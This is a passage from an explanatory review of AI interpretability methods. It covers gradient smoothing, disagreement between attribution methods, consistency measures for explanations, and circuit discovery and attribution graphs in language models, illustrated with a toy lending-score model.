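SmoothGrad makes gradients more stable by averaging them over noisy copies of the input. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained two image networks on separate sets of 500,000 photographs and compared the networks' heatmaps for the same test images. Without smoothing, the two networks' 500 highest-scoring pixels had an average overlap of 0.061, where 1 is a perfect match. Smoothing doubled this to 0.122. But in their experiments, more smoothing also moved the heatmaps further from the network's actual gradient.

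In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) describe a similar drawback. Image networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, which makes their gradients noisy. Methods such as GradCAM produce smoother heatmaps, but they do so by, in effect, explaining a smoother substitute for the network. The paper calls the resulting distortion an "explanation gap".

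Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing can instead improve both properties. On handwritten digits, it lowered the maximum sensitivity of gradients from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On larger photographs, sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.24. Too much smoothing raised infidelity again.

They also prove an upper limit on the infidelity of a smoothed explanation:

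infidelity after smoothing ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the explanations nearby

C₁ is small if the model's response to changes varies little between nearby inputs, relative to the errors of the explanations at those inputs. C₂ is small if those errors point in different directions, so that they cancel when the explanations are averaged. For example, if C₁ is 0.04 and C₂ is 0.5, the infidelity after smoothing is at most 83% of the average infidelity of the nearby explanations. The bound only makes sense for C₁ below 0.25, where its denominator is positive, although the paper states the result for C₁ up to about 0.71.

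These findings are compatible because the two papers measure different things. Ye and Farnia's "fidelity" is closeness to the unsmoothed gradient, which describes only the effect of tiny changes to the input. Yeh and colleagues test how well attributions predict the effect of large changes.

Suppose a refusal score stays flat for $4,000 of extra debt, rises by 5 points over the next $1,000, and then repeats this pattern. The gradient is either 0 or 5 points per $1,000, while its average over any $5,000 range is 1 point per $1,000. The average correctly predicts that paying off $5,000 lowers the score by 5 points, whereas the gradient predicts a fall of either 0 or 25 points. But if someone on a flat stretch pays off $100, the score stays the same, as the gradient predicts, while the average predicts a fall of 0.1 points.

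Averaging over too wide a range can hide an effect completely. In the model whose output rises until debt reaches $40,000 and then falls, suppose the output is back at its starting level when debt reaches $100,000. The average gradient from $0 to $100,000 is then 0, as if debt didn't matter.

### Models with the same predictions

Some researchers want two models with similar predictions to have similar explanations. *Properties of Explanations* calls this requirement "somewhat tricky" because the models may use different features to reach the same predictions. This is known as the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

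The earlier lending model that ignores debt is an example. If everyone in the data with high debt also has a missed payment, it scores them all as the original model does. But against a spotless baseline, its Shapley values for the missed payment and the debt are 30 and 0, while the original model's are 15 and 15. A method that gave both models the same values would be wrong about at least one of them, and using the averages, 22.5 and 7.5, would be wrong about both.

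The difference matters to a refused applicant who clears the missed payment but keeps the debt. The original model still gives a score of 60, while the model that ignores debt gives 30, which is low enough for the lender to grant the loan.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared how SHAP ranked the features in pairs of models that gave the same predictions. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.5. The rankings agreed much more between models of the same type than between models of different types, such as a set of decision trees and a linear model.

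Thackshanaramana attributes this gap to interactions between features. If an outcome depends on education multiplied by experience, trees can learn the product, but a linear model, even with more data, has to approximate it by spreading weight over education, experience and any features correlated with them.

However, the paper defines a prediction as a yes-or-no answer. Two models that give an applicant scores of 51 and 90 would count as equivalent because both would refuse, though their SHAP values would add up to different totals. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from models that behave differently. The main conclusion still holds that models can make the same decisions for different reasons.

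The paper calls the result an "explanation lottery". In its example, two models rate a defendant as high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age. But if a court uses only the first model, the second model's explanation is irrelevant to this defendant. The arbitrary part is the choice of model, and a more consistent explanation method wouldn't make it less arbitrary.

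Asking for agreement between models is more reasonable when the aim is to learn about the world. Ye and Farnia mention researchers who used heatmaps to find the part of a retinal photograph that relates to anaemia. If a network trained on different patients highlighted a different part, the first result might be an accident of training. Someone debugging a single network has no such reason to leave its peculiarities out of the explanation, so Ye and Farnia recommend prioritising fidelity for debugging and stability for discovery.

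### Agreement with a distilled copy

In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) tested a method's faithfulness by comparing its explanations of two models. They distilled each language model into a smaller copy trained to imitate its outputs. They then used the same method to score the importance of each word for both models, and correlated the scores. A high correlation counts in favour of the method.

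The test covered three kinds of language model. For a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the copy had 4 layers instead of 16. The correlations for the transformer, across four collections of text, were:

| Method | Correlation between original and copy |
|---|---|
| plain gradient | 0.10 to 0.29 |
| integrated gradients | 0.22 to 0.45 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.57 to 0.69 |

These results show that SmoothGrad is the most faithful of the three only if the copy works in the same way as the original. Ding and Koehn reason that a copy trained to mimic a model's behaviour will make decisions in a similar way. But on data where everyone with high debt has a missed payment, the lending model that ignores debt gives the same outputs as the original, even though the true attributions differ. The test would 

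lower a faithful method's score for reporting this difference, while giving a perfect score to a method that always returns the same explanation.

SmoothGrad may also have done well partly because it smooths. Ye and Farnia found that smoothing makes heatmaps more alike even for networks with different architectures, and the same could be true for words. Another reason for doubt is that some of Ding and Koehn's copies were much easier to explain than their originals. For one older type of network, integrated gradients put the right kind of noun first in 80% of cases on the original and 98% on the copy. Such a large difference suggests that the copy may work somewhat differently.

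Their other test changes the input. If a model predicts "she" after "The nun bought the son a gift because", the importance of each word should stay about the same when "nun" is replaced with "woman" and "son" with "boy". This is a more convincing use of stability, because the grammatical problem is the same in both sentences. The test still assumes that the model processes "nun" and "woman" in the same way.

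This test also showed that explanations can become more plausible without becoming more faithful. On one set of sentences, SmoothGrad raised the share of another older network's explanations that put the right kind of noun first from 30% to 95%, but the correlation between explanations of the original and altered sentences fell slightly, from 0.53 to 0.48.

### Methods that disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction by the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often encountered such disagreements. Nearly all of them thought it meaningless to compare the raw numbers from different methods. They instead compared the top features, their order and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

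Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. For the refused applicant, removing one feature at a time ranks the short history and the low income highest, while Shapley values give a three-way tie for first place. If the tie is broken in favor of the missed payment and the debt, feature agreement for the top two is 0, even though neither calculation contains an error.

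They compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The results varied widely:

- On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions.
- On photographs divided into regions, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the regions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90.
- On the individual pixels of those photographs, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

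The methods tended to disagree more on neural networks than on a simpler statistical model. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to explain correctly, so the methods produce different false explanations. Another possible explanation is that the methods are right about different things, as Shapley values and single removals are on the lending model.

They then showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned plausibility, or how well the explanation matched the participant's intuition. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, only two proposed measuring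 fidelity.

### Why agreement proves little

Explanation methods can agree because they share assumptions. On the data about defendants, Krishna and colleagues found that gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and that integrated gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input. Each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the second, probably because the first pair measures rates and the second measures amounts. The result of a majority vote would therefore depend on how many methods of each kind it included.

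*Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces disagreements between methods to five choices that users rarely see: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the quantity a method passes back through a network. If two methods share all of these choices and still disagree, one of them probably contains an error or has used too few samples. If they differ on any of them, they may just be measuring different things. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies explanations of models that detect floods in radar images, notes that even a single method can give different explanations when its settings change. It treats strong disagreement as a warning to check further, but adds that explanations that agree closely "can still be jointly wrong".

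In the lending model, for example, the plain gradient and the single removals both give 0, 0, 15 and 5 for the refused applicant. Anyone who took this agreement as proof that the numbers were right would conclude that neither the missed payment nor the debt contributed to the refusal, although the lender would have granted the loan if both had been absent.

Averaging the methods doesn't solve the problem. The average of the Shapley values and the single removals is 7.5, 7.5, 15 and 5, which adds up to 35 instead of 50 and also gives the wrong effect for clearing the debt alone. Its infidelity lies between those of the two methods:

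| Attribution | Infidelity, one mark removed | Infidelity, all four marks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 112.5 | 0 |
| single removals | 0 | 900 |
| their average | 28.1 | 225 |

Averaging the results of different methods can be a sensible hedge for someone who doesn't know which kind of change matters. Someone who does know is better off using the method that suits it. Averaging is much more useful when the results are noisy estimates of the same quantity, as when a program repeatedly approximates the same Shapley values from random samples.

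Another option is to train the model so that explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds their agreement to the training objective, so that a developer can control the amount of disagreement. This can produce a simpler model that is easier to explain. If the lender replaced the OR with separate additions of 15 points, Shapley values, gradients and single removals would all correctly give 15, 15, 15 and 5. But someone with only a missed payment and a short history would now score 40 instead of 55 and get the loan, so the lender would have changed its decisions to make them easier to explain. Training can also reward agreement on an error. Gradients and single removals give the same wrong explanation of this refusal by the original model, so an objective that compared only those two methods would not correct it.

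*GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the input space in which the explanations agree, without changing the model. This works well on the lending model. Among applicants with high debt, the score is 40, plus 15 for a short history and 5 for a low income. If applicants are compared only with others in that group, Shapley values and single removals both give 0 to the missed payment, 15 to the short history and 5 to the low income. The agreement is informative because the OR that caused the disagreement has no effect within the group. Restricting the region doesn't always work, because correlated features can make methods disagree even without interactions.

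### Inputs with the same explanation

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define consistency in a way that does bear on faithfulness. Inputs that get the same explanation should also get the same prediction. If *e*(*x*) is the explanation of input *x*, and *y* is another input drawn at random from the population, then

consistency at *x* = P( *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) given that *e*(*y*) = *e*(*x*) )

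The consistency of a whole method is the average over all inputs. It equals the chance of guessing someone's decision correctly by copying the decision of a random person with the same explanation. If all sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common, explanations of the lender's decisions score as follows:

| Explanation | Consistency |
|---|---|
| the same words for everyone | 0.53 |
| whether the credit history is short | 0.81 |
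| whether there is a short history with a missed payment or high debt | 1 |
| all four facts about the applicant | 1 |
| 50 points to low income for every refusal, 0 for every loan | 1 |

The constant explanation was perfectly stable, but it scores badly here because refused and accepted applicants get the same one. It would score better if the lender refused nearly everyone. An explanation that mentions only the credit history scores below 1 because two kinds of applicant have a short history but get the loan. A score below 1 therefore shows that the explanation leaves out something that affects the decision.

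A perfect score doesn't show that the explanation is true. In the last row, every refusal is attributed to low income, which never changes a decision, but a reader can still tell refusals from loans by the number 50. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP has perfect consistency. This follows from additive completeness, because with a fixed starting value, two inputs with the same attributions must have the same output. A method that assigns the whole difference between the starting value and the output to one arbitrary feature is perfectly consistent for the same reason. Gradients fail the test unless they come with a constant, because two inputs can have the same gradient and different outputs.

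Dasgupta and colleagues also define sufficiency, a measure that catches some false explanations that consistency misses. It covers every input that an explanation applies to, including inputs that received a different explanation. If a model labels one picture "savannah" because it contains a zebra, it should give the same label to every picture with a zebra, even one whose label was explained by a baobab tree. "Refused because of low income" scores poorly on sufficiency, since the lender refuses only three of the eight kinds of applicant with a low income. But it is often unclear when a list of attributions applies to another input, so Dasgupta and colleagues assess SHAP and LIME only for consistency.

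### Explanations too specific to check

To estimate consistency from a sample of *n* inputs, Dasgupta and colleagues compare each input with the others that got the same explanation:

estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ over the sample of (*A* − 1) / (*N* − 1), counting 0 whenever *N* = 1

*N* is the number of sampled inputs with the same explanation, including the input itself, and *A* is how many of those also have the same prediction. Suppose that in a sample of ten loan applicants, five get the explanation "short history", and the model refuses four of them and approves one. Four others get "long history" and are all approved, and the last applicant gets an explanation nobody else has. The four refused applicants score 3/4 each, the approved applicant with a short history scores 0, the four with a long history score 1 each, and the last applicant scores 0. The estimate is the average of these scores,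 7/10.

An explanation that nobody else receives is perfectly consistent by definition, because there is nothing to contradict it. A refusal letter that listed forty exact figures from an applicant's file would be consistent in this sense even if the model had used only one of them. The estimator guards against this by giving unique explanations no credit, as an experiment with film reviews shows. The model was a weighted sum of words, and the explanation was one of the following:

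| Explanation of a review | Estimated consistency |
|---|---|
| the word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 |
| words chosen by the anchors method | 0.54 |
| the first word | 0.37 |
| every word | 0.0 |

Quoting every word has a true consistency of 1, but its estimated consistency was 0 because all the explanations were different. No estimator can fix this in general. Dasgupta and colleagues show this by constructing two explanation methods that look identical on any finite sample, although one has a true consistency of 1 and the other 0.5.

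When explanations do repeat, the sample size needed grows with the number of distinct explanations. The researchers tested this using decision trees as both model and explanation, so the true score was 1. A tree with 2,048 possible explanations needed about 4,300 samples for the estimate to reach 0.9. Shorter explanations are usually easier to check because more people share them.

SHAP has the same problem, since two people rarely get exactly the same attributions. On census data about income, its estimated consistency was 0.02 despite the guarantee of 1. Coarse rounding raised the estimate to 0.95, and keeping only the signs of the attributions gave 0.68. Both higher figures are for simplified explanations, which contain less information than the originals.

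The scores also depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two groups with different shares of high earners. Anchors had the highest consistency in the first group (0.93), while rounded SHAP values had the highest in the second (0.89). A lender that tested its explanations on past applicants would therefore need to test them again after moving into a new market, even with the same model.

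## Circuits inside language models

Two networks can give the same output for every input but compute it differently, so comparing inputs with outputs can't tell them apart. Because a circuit is a claim about the computation itself, researchers have to test it by changing the network's internal parts.

Most language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and process them in layers. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block called an MLP, which transforms the information at each token separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to a running total at each token, and the model turns the final total into a score for every possible next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers often use to study circuits, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

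*Ablating* a head means replacing its output with a value that doesn't carry the information of interest, such as zero or the head's average output. To run a circuit on its own, researchers ablate everything outside it.

### Three tests for a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out three criteria. Let *M* be the whole model, *C* the circuit, and F a measure of how well either performs a task on average. Then:

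- *Faithfulness*: |F(*M*) − F(*C*)| is small. The circuit alone does about as well as the model.
- *Completeness*: |F(*C* without *K*) − F(*M* without *K*)| is small for every set *K* of the circuit's parts. The circuit and the model still match after we remove the same parts from both.
- *Minimality*: for every part *v* of the circuit, there is a set *K* of other parts for which |F(*C* without *K*) − F(*C* without *K* and *v*)| is large. Each part matters in some context.

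This kind of faithfulness corresponds to sufficiency for input features. It is a fairly weak test because it compares averages. A circuit that is overconfident on half the sentences and underconfident by the same amount on the other half would pass.

Suppose a neural network computes the lending score using two identical units, A and B. Each switches on for a missed payment, high debt or both, and the network adds 30 points if at least one unit is on. A circuit that has everything except unit B gives the refused applicant a score of 60, the same as the whole network, so it is perfectly faithful. But the circuit is incomplete. If we remove unit A from both the circuit and the network, the circuit's score falls to 30 while the network's stays at 60, because B is still on.

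Including both units, A and B, makes the circuit complete and lets each unit pass the minimality test. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing A after B lowers the score by 30 points.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues applied these tests to GPT-2 small as it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. F is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. F averages 3.56, and the correct name scores higher 99.3% of the time.

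Their circuit has 26 heads, which work roughly as follows:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. "Name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

When the researchers ablated all the name movers at once, F fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They added the eight of these with the largest effect to the circuit as "backup name movers". They suspect that the backups come from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so trains the model to work without them. The name movers would have seemed unimportant if judged only by the effect of removing them, just as the missed payment and the debt get no points when each is removed alone.

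The 26-head circuit differs from the model by 0.46 and achieves 87% of the model's performance. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and some heads that make the right name less likely, differs by only 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit is the better explanation, but it does badly on completeness. When the researchers removed random sets of heads, or all the heads of one kind, from both the model and the simpler circuit, the model did much better because it still had its backup heads.

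The larger circuit passed those checks but failed a harder one. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers built sets one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. The mismatch reached 3.09, nearly all of the original 3.56, and the simple circuit did about as badly. Every head passed the minimality test, although some changed the result by only about 1%.

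The circuit also covers only attention heads. The MLPs ran intact throughout, so even a perfect completeness score would have left their contribution unexplained. The model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are ablated.

Better evidence for the circuit comes from a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence that repeated "Mary" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without knowing about the circuit, but the result supports their account of what the heads do.

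### A circuit with many small parts

In larger models, the work can be spread over many more heads. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models learn from examples in a prompt. Their prompts list sentences followed by arbitrary labels, for instance "bar" after complaints and "foo" after compliments, and end with a new sentence for the model to label. In Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads, they found these main steps:

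1. About twenty "writer" heads store, at each label, the class of the sentence before it.
2. Two "query" heads work out the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety "reader" heads look for labels stored with the same class and collect them, and later parts of the model turn the result into an answer.
4. About two dozen "brake" heads push against the most recent label, which corrects the readers' bias towards recent examples.

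A further signal switches the reading on when a label has appeared more than once.

To test faithfulness, Gao and Gao kept the heads they had identified and replaced the output of every other head at the last token with its output on another prompt with the same labels. They measured the answer margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one:

| Heads kept | Margin, symbol labels | Margin, rare-word labels |
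|---|---|---|
| all | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 identified heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 identified heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| random set of about 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| none | −0.14 | 0.19 |

They say in their summary that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. For symbol labels, this version of the test gives 49%. They found the other 110 of the 189 heads using labels with ordinary meanings, such as "animal" and "food".

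The 189-head circuit does better than the intact model, but by the formula for faithfulness it is less faithful than the 79-head circuit. On symbol labels, the gap between circuit and model grows from 0.28 to 0.89. On balance, the heads left out of the larger circuit lower the margin, so replacing them raises it. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. That is reasonable if the aim is to find everything that helps produce the right answer, but a complete account of the margin would also have to include whatever lowers it.

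The test is also limited because it replaces heads only at the last token, so the earlier steps that store information at the labels run as normal. It shows that the identified heads can read this information, but the evidence for how the information gets there comes from other experiments.

No single reader or brake is necessary. Removing one reader lowers the margin by at most 0.09, and removing one brake raises it by at most 0.13. Removing twenty readers together lowers it by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads has almost no effect. Removing 24 brakes raises it by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads. Gao and Gao did not run the minimality test of Wang and colleagues, and these results don't show that the circuit would fail it, because a head can pass by having an effect once other heads are removed.

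The paper attributes the large number of heads partly to their limited output. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven. But the reader heads aren't interchangeable. On rare-word labels, removing seventeen of the top twenty lowered the margin by 0.89, and quadrupling the output of the remaining three still left it 0.46 below normal.

The description "heads that find labels with a matching class" is short and covers all ninety heads, so it is a better explanation for a person to read than a list of them. Grouping a missed payment and high debt under "repayment concerns" shortens an explanation in the same way. The description works only if the heads share a role, which is why the comparison with random groups matters.

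### The choice of replacement value

Ablation needs a replacement value, just as attribution needs a baseline. Zero is the simplest choice, but later parts of a network may rely on a head's usual output. Wang and colleagues instead used each head's average output over similar sentences with three different names. An average keeps only the information that the sentences share. If they had averaged over their original sentences, in which one name always appears twice, the ablated heads would still have signalled a repeated name.

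In Gao and Gao's study, this choice determined whether the test could rank circuits at all. When they used averages from ordinary text, the margin on rare-word labels fell from 1.13 to −0.79 with the identified heads kept, −0.83 with a random set kept and −0.82 with no heads kept, so the test could not distinguish a good circuit from an empty one. These averages were much further from the heads' normal outputs on these prompts, and the late layers therefore received inputs unlike any they had processed before.

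They also made the opposite mistake. In an early version, they took the replacement from the next prompt in their list, which had the same sentences with a different pair of labels. The supposedly removed heads therefore still supplied helpful information. The 79 heads appeared to outperform the intact model by 0.49 on symbol labels, but after the correction they were 0.28 below it.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score, out of two of the same size, also has the better behaviour score. They used four automated methods to find circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models. The faithfulness score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. The behaviour score measured, for most tasks, how often the circuit's answer agreed with the model's on new prompts. When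 replacement values came from other prompts, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score had the worse behaviour score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. When the replacement values were zeros, the range was 37.6% to 44.1%.

In the first range, the preferred circuits were worse by only about 1 to 2 percentage points on average, and each task had just 100 test prompts, so chance probably accounts for some of the reversals. Others may occur because the two scores measure different things. A tiny change in probability can flip a nearly tied answer, while a large change elsewhere may not affect the answer. The behaviour test also used ablation, so it doesn't directly show which circuit is closer to what the intact model does. The losses were larger with zero ablation, averaging nearly 12 points for one method.

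Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the altered signals that a circuit receives when everything around it has been replaced. They restored some of the model's original signals in 100 misranked pairs of circuits, and the faithfulness score then ranked the better circuit higher in 96 of them. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, which made some successes likely, but each successful restoration also had to work on new prompts.

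Methodological choices can lead careful researchers to incompatible results. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods had made their results impossible to compare. Even measuring a circuit's effect in probabilities instead of raw scores can change which components rank as most important.

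### One task, several circuits

A circuit can also change with the wording of the prompt. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small matched verbs to their subjects. The prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections.

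Researchers often average over many templates to find the circuit for a task. If the model uses different circuits for different templates, the average may describe none of them well. A method that returned the same circuit for every template would then be wrong, even though it would look more consistent. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways.

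Some of the variation comes from the methods. One popular method, EAP-IG, applies integrated gradients to the connections inside a network. It multiplies the total change in an internal signal by the average gradient along the path from one input to another. This can rank connections wrongly when the signal changes unevenly along that path.

Suppose the input moves steadily from 0 to 1, and α is its position. One signal equals α² and adds its square to the output. Another equals α and adds 0.9 times its value. When the input reaches 1, the signals add 1 and 0.9, so removing the first has the larger effect. EAP-IG scores them ⅔ and 0.9, which reverses the order. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the signal's change during that step, which gives the correct scores of 1 and 0.9. In their experiments, circuits found this way were at least as stable across samples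 of data as those found with EAP-IG.

They also explain why a good circuit can get a terrible score on an individual prompt. They define unfaithfulness as

| 1 − (effect in the circuit) / (effect in the model) |

where the effect is how far the output changes between two contrasting prompts. If it is 0.50 in the model and 0.54 in the circuit, the unfaithfulness is 0.08. If it is 0.01 in the model and 0.05 in the circuit, the unfaithfulness is 4, although the circuit is off by 0.04 both times. The second score mostly reflects how little the model responded.

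### How small a circuit can be

Ablating more of a network usually makes the remaining circuit less faithful, so researchers have to decide how much faithfulness to give up for a smaller circuit. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a program to make this decision while removing connections from GPT-2 small, which has about 32,000. Like LIME, it puts a price on length:

value = *w* × (share of candidate connections removed) − λ × (shortfall from a faithfulness target)

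Missing the target incurs a large penalty because λ is much larger than *w*. The penalty is zero once the circuit reaches the target, so the optimization then favors cutting the circuit further.

After a little extra training on each of seven new tasks, the program found circuits with 290 to 700 connections and faithfulness of 0.89 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. Larger circuits were not always more faithful. On simple syllogisms, the program's first attempt kept 1,175 connections and reached 0.83, while the later one kept 290 and reached 0.92. A large circuit may therefore result from a poor search. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) handle the trade-off between size and faithfulness by choosing a size first and then estimating a circuit of that size that approximates the model's output.

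Even "minimal" has several meanings. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades, using a toy model with two yes-or-no inputs, *p* and *q*. It has six parts, which compute *q*, *p*, *p*, *p* XOR *q*, *p* XOR *q*, and a constant 0. XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, and the model combines all six parts by XOR. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always *q*. Numbering the parts in that order, the four grades are:

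| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | removing at least one of its parts breaks it | all six parts |
| locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | parts 2 and 4 |
| cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer parts | part 1 |

The first grade of minimality is so weak that the whole model meets it. The second requires that removing any single part of the circuit changes the output, but a circuit can meet this condition and still contain unnecessary parts. For example, removing any one of parts 1, 2 and 3 may change the output, yet parts 2 and 3 can be removed together because they cancel each other.

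To find minimal reasons over inputs, we only need to try deleting each feature once, because fixing an extra feature never breaks the guarantee. But adding a part to a circuit can break its faithfulness, as adding part 2 to part 1 does here, so deleting parts one at a time doesn't guarantee a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that it does guarantee one if the faithfulness test covers a whole range of inputs and a range of replacement values at least as wide, and if a technical condition on how internal signals can combine also holds.

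One study used software that proves facts about neural networks to find circuits whose outputs stay close to the full network's throughout a small region around each input. On four image datasets, circuits that researchers would have accepted after testing sampled inputs stayed close throughout the region only 9.5% to 46.5% of the time. The proved circuits always did and were only slightly larger, but they took far longer to find. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, the average time rose from less than a second to about 50 minutes. These were small vision networks, and proofs of this kind are not yet feasible for the leading language models.

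None of the four grades rewards completeness in the sense of Wang and colleagues. In the lending network with two identical units, a circuit that includes both is complete but not even locally minimal, because it stays faithful when either unit is removed. The smaller circuit leaves out the backup. A developer who wants to reproduce the score needs only one of the units, but one who wants to remove the 30 points has to know about both.

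### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLPs can be inconvenient units for an explanation, since a single one may take part in many unrelated behaviours. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, uses learned features instead. A feature here is a pattern of activity inside the model, such as one that appears when the text is about a particular city.

The method uses a *transcoder*, a separate network trained to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs using only a few active features at a time. Putting it in place of the MLPs gives a *replacement model*. For a single prompt, researchers can draw an *attribution graph*, which links the input tokens to the active features and the features to possible outputs. Each link shows one node's direct effect on another. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes these graphs and lets users change a feature to see how the model's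 output changes.

A transcoder never reproduces the MLPs perfectly, so the graph also contains *error nodes*, which supply the difference between the MLPs' real output and the reconstruction. With these nodes added and attention held fixed as it was in the original run, the replacement model gives exactly the original output for that prompt. This resembles additive completeness, and like additive completeness it can hold even when the explanation is very poor, because the error nodes make up for whatever the features fail to explain.

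Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that we can trace back to the input tokens through features alone. The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that matter more for the output.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its influence from one feature and 20% from an error node, and that feature gets 75% from the input tokens and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature has a weight of 0.8:

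(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8) = 78%

The completeness score is higher because it counts each step that features explain, even when the path later reaches an error node. It is unrelated to the completeness test for circuits, which measures what happens after parts are removed. A graph could score 100% and still leave out a backup that is inactive on the prompt being studied.

A full graph is usually too large to read, so researchers prune it by dropping nodes and links with little influence on the output. The pruned graph is shorter but explains less. Pruning can also hide many small influences that matter together, like those of the readers in Qwen3-4B.

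Because attention is held fixed, the graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why a head attended to the first. For the task that Gao and Gao studied, this would omit much of what we want to know, because whether the readers produce the right answer depends on which labels they attend to. The replacement model may also reach the same output by a different route from the original. Changing a feature's activity in the original model and checking whether the predicted effects follow is therefore a better test than comparing outputs.

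### Few features or an accurate reconstruction

The size of an attribution graph depends partly on how its features were learned. A common way to train them is to minimise

reconstruction error + λ × total feature activity

A larger λ leaves fewer features active on each prompt, which makes the graph easier to read, but the reconstruction gets worse.

In the simplest case, one feature with activity *a* has to reproduce a signal of size *s*. Training minimises (*s* − *a*)² + λ*a*, so the best activity is *s* − λ/2, or 0 if that would be negative. If λ is 2, a signal of 3 gets an activity of 2, and a signal of 0.8 gets none. The missing 1 and 0.8 end up in error nodes. The penalty therefore removes weak features and understates strong ones, as the complexity penalty did with attributions for the lending score. Researchers can reduce the understatement with penalties that depend more on the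 number of active features than on how active they are, but they still have to choose how many features to allow.

Features can be hard to understand even when few are active. Two features describe the refusal well if one stands for "missed payment or high debt" and the other for "short history". A transcoder could also learn a single feature for "applicants like this one", which would give a shorter description but explain almost nothing.

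### Models trained to have smaller circuits

Another option is to train the language model so that its circuits are small to begin with. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, lists several ways to do this, including training with sparse features, sparse attention or sparse weights. Sparse weights are mostly zero, so each unit in the network can interact with only a few others.

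In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained language models in which most weights were zero. The models' circuits were easier to understand and often contained units that matched natural concepts, but making the weights sparser reduced the models' capability. Larger models offered a better balance between capability and interpretability, though the researchers had trouble keeping circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Qwen3-4B, by comparison, has about four billion parameters.

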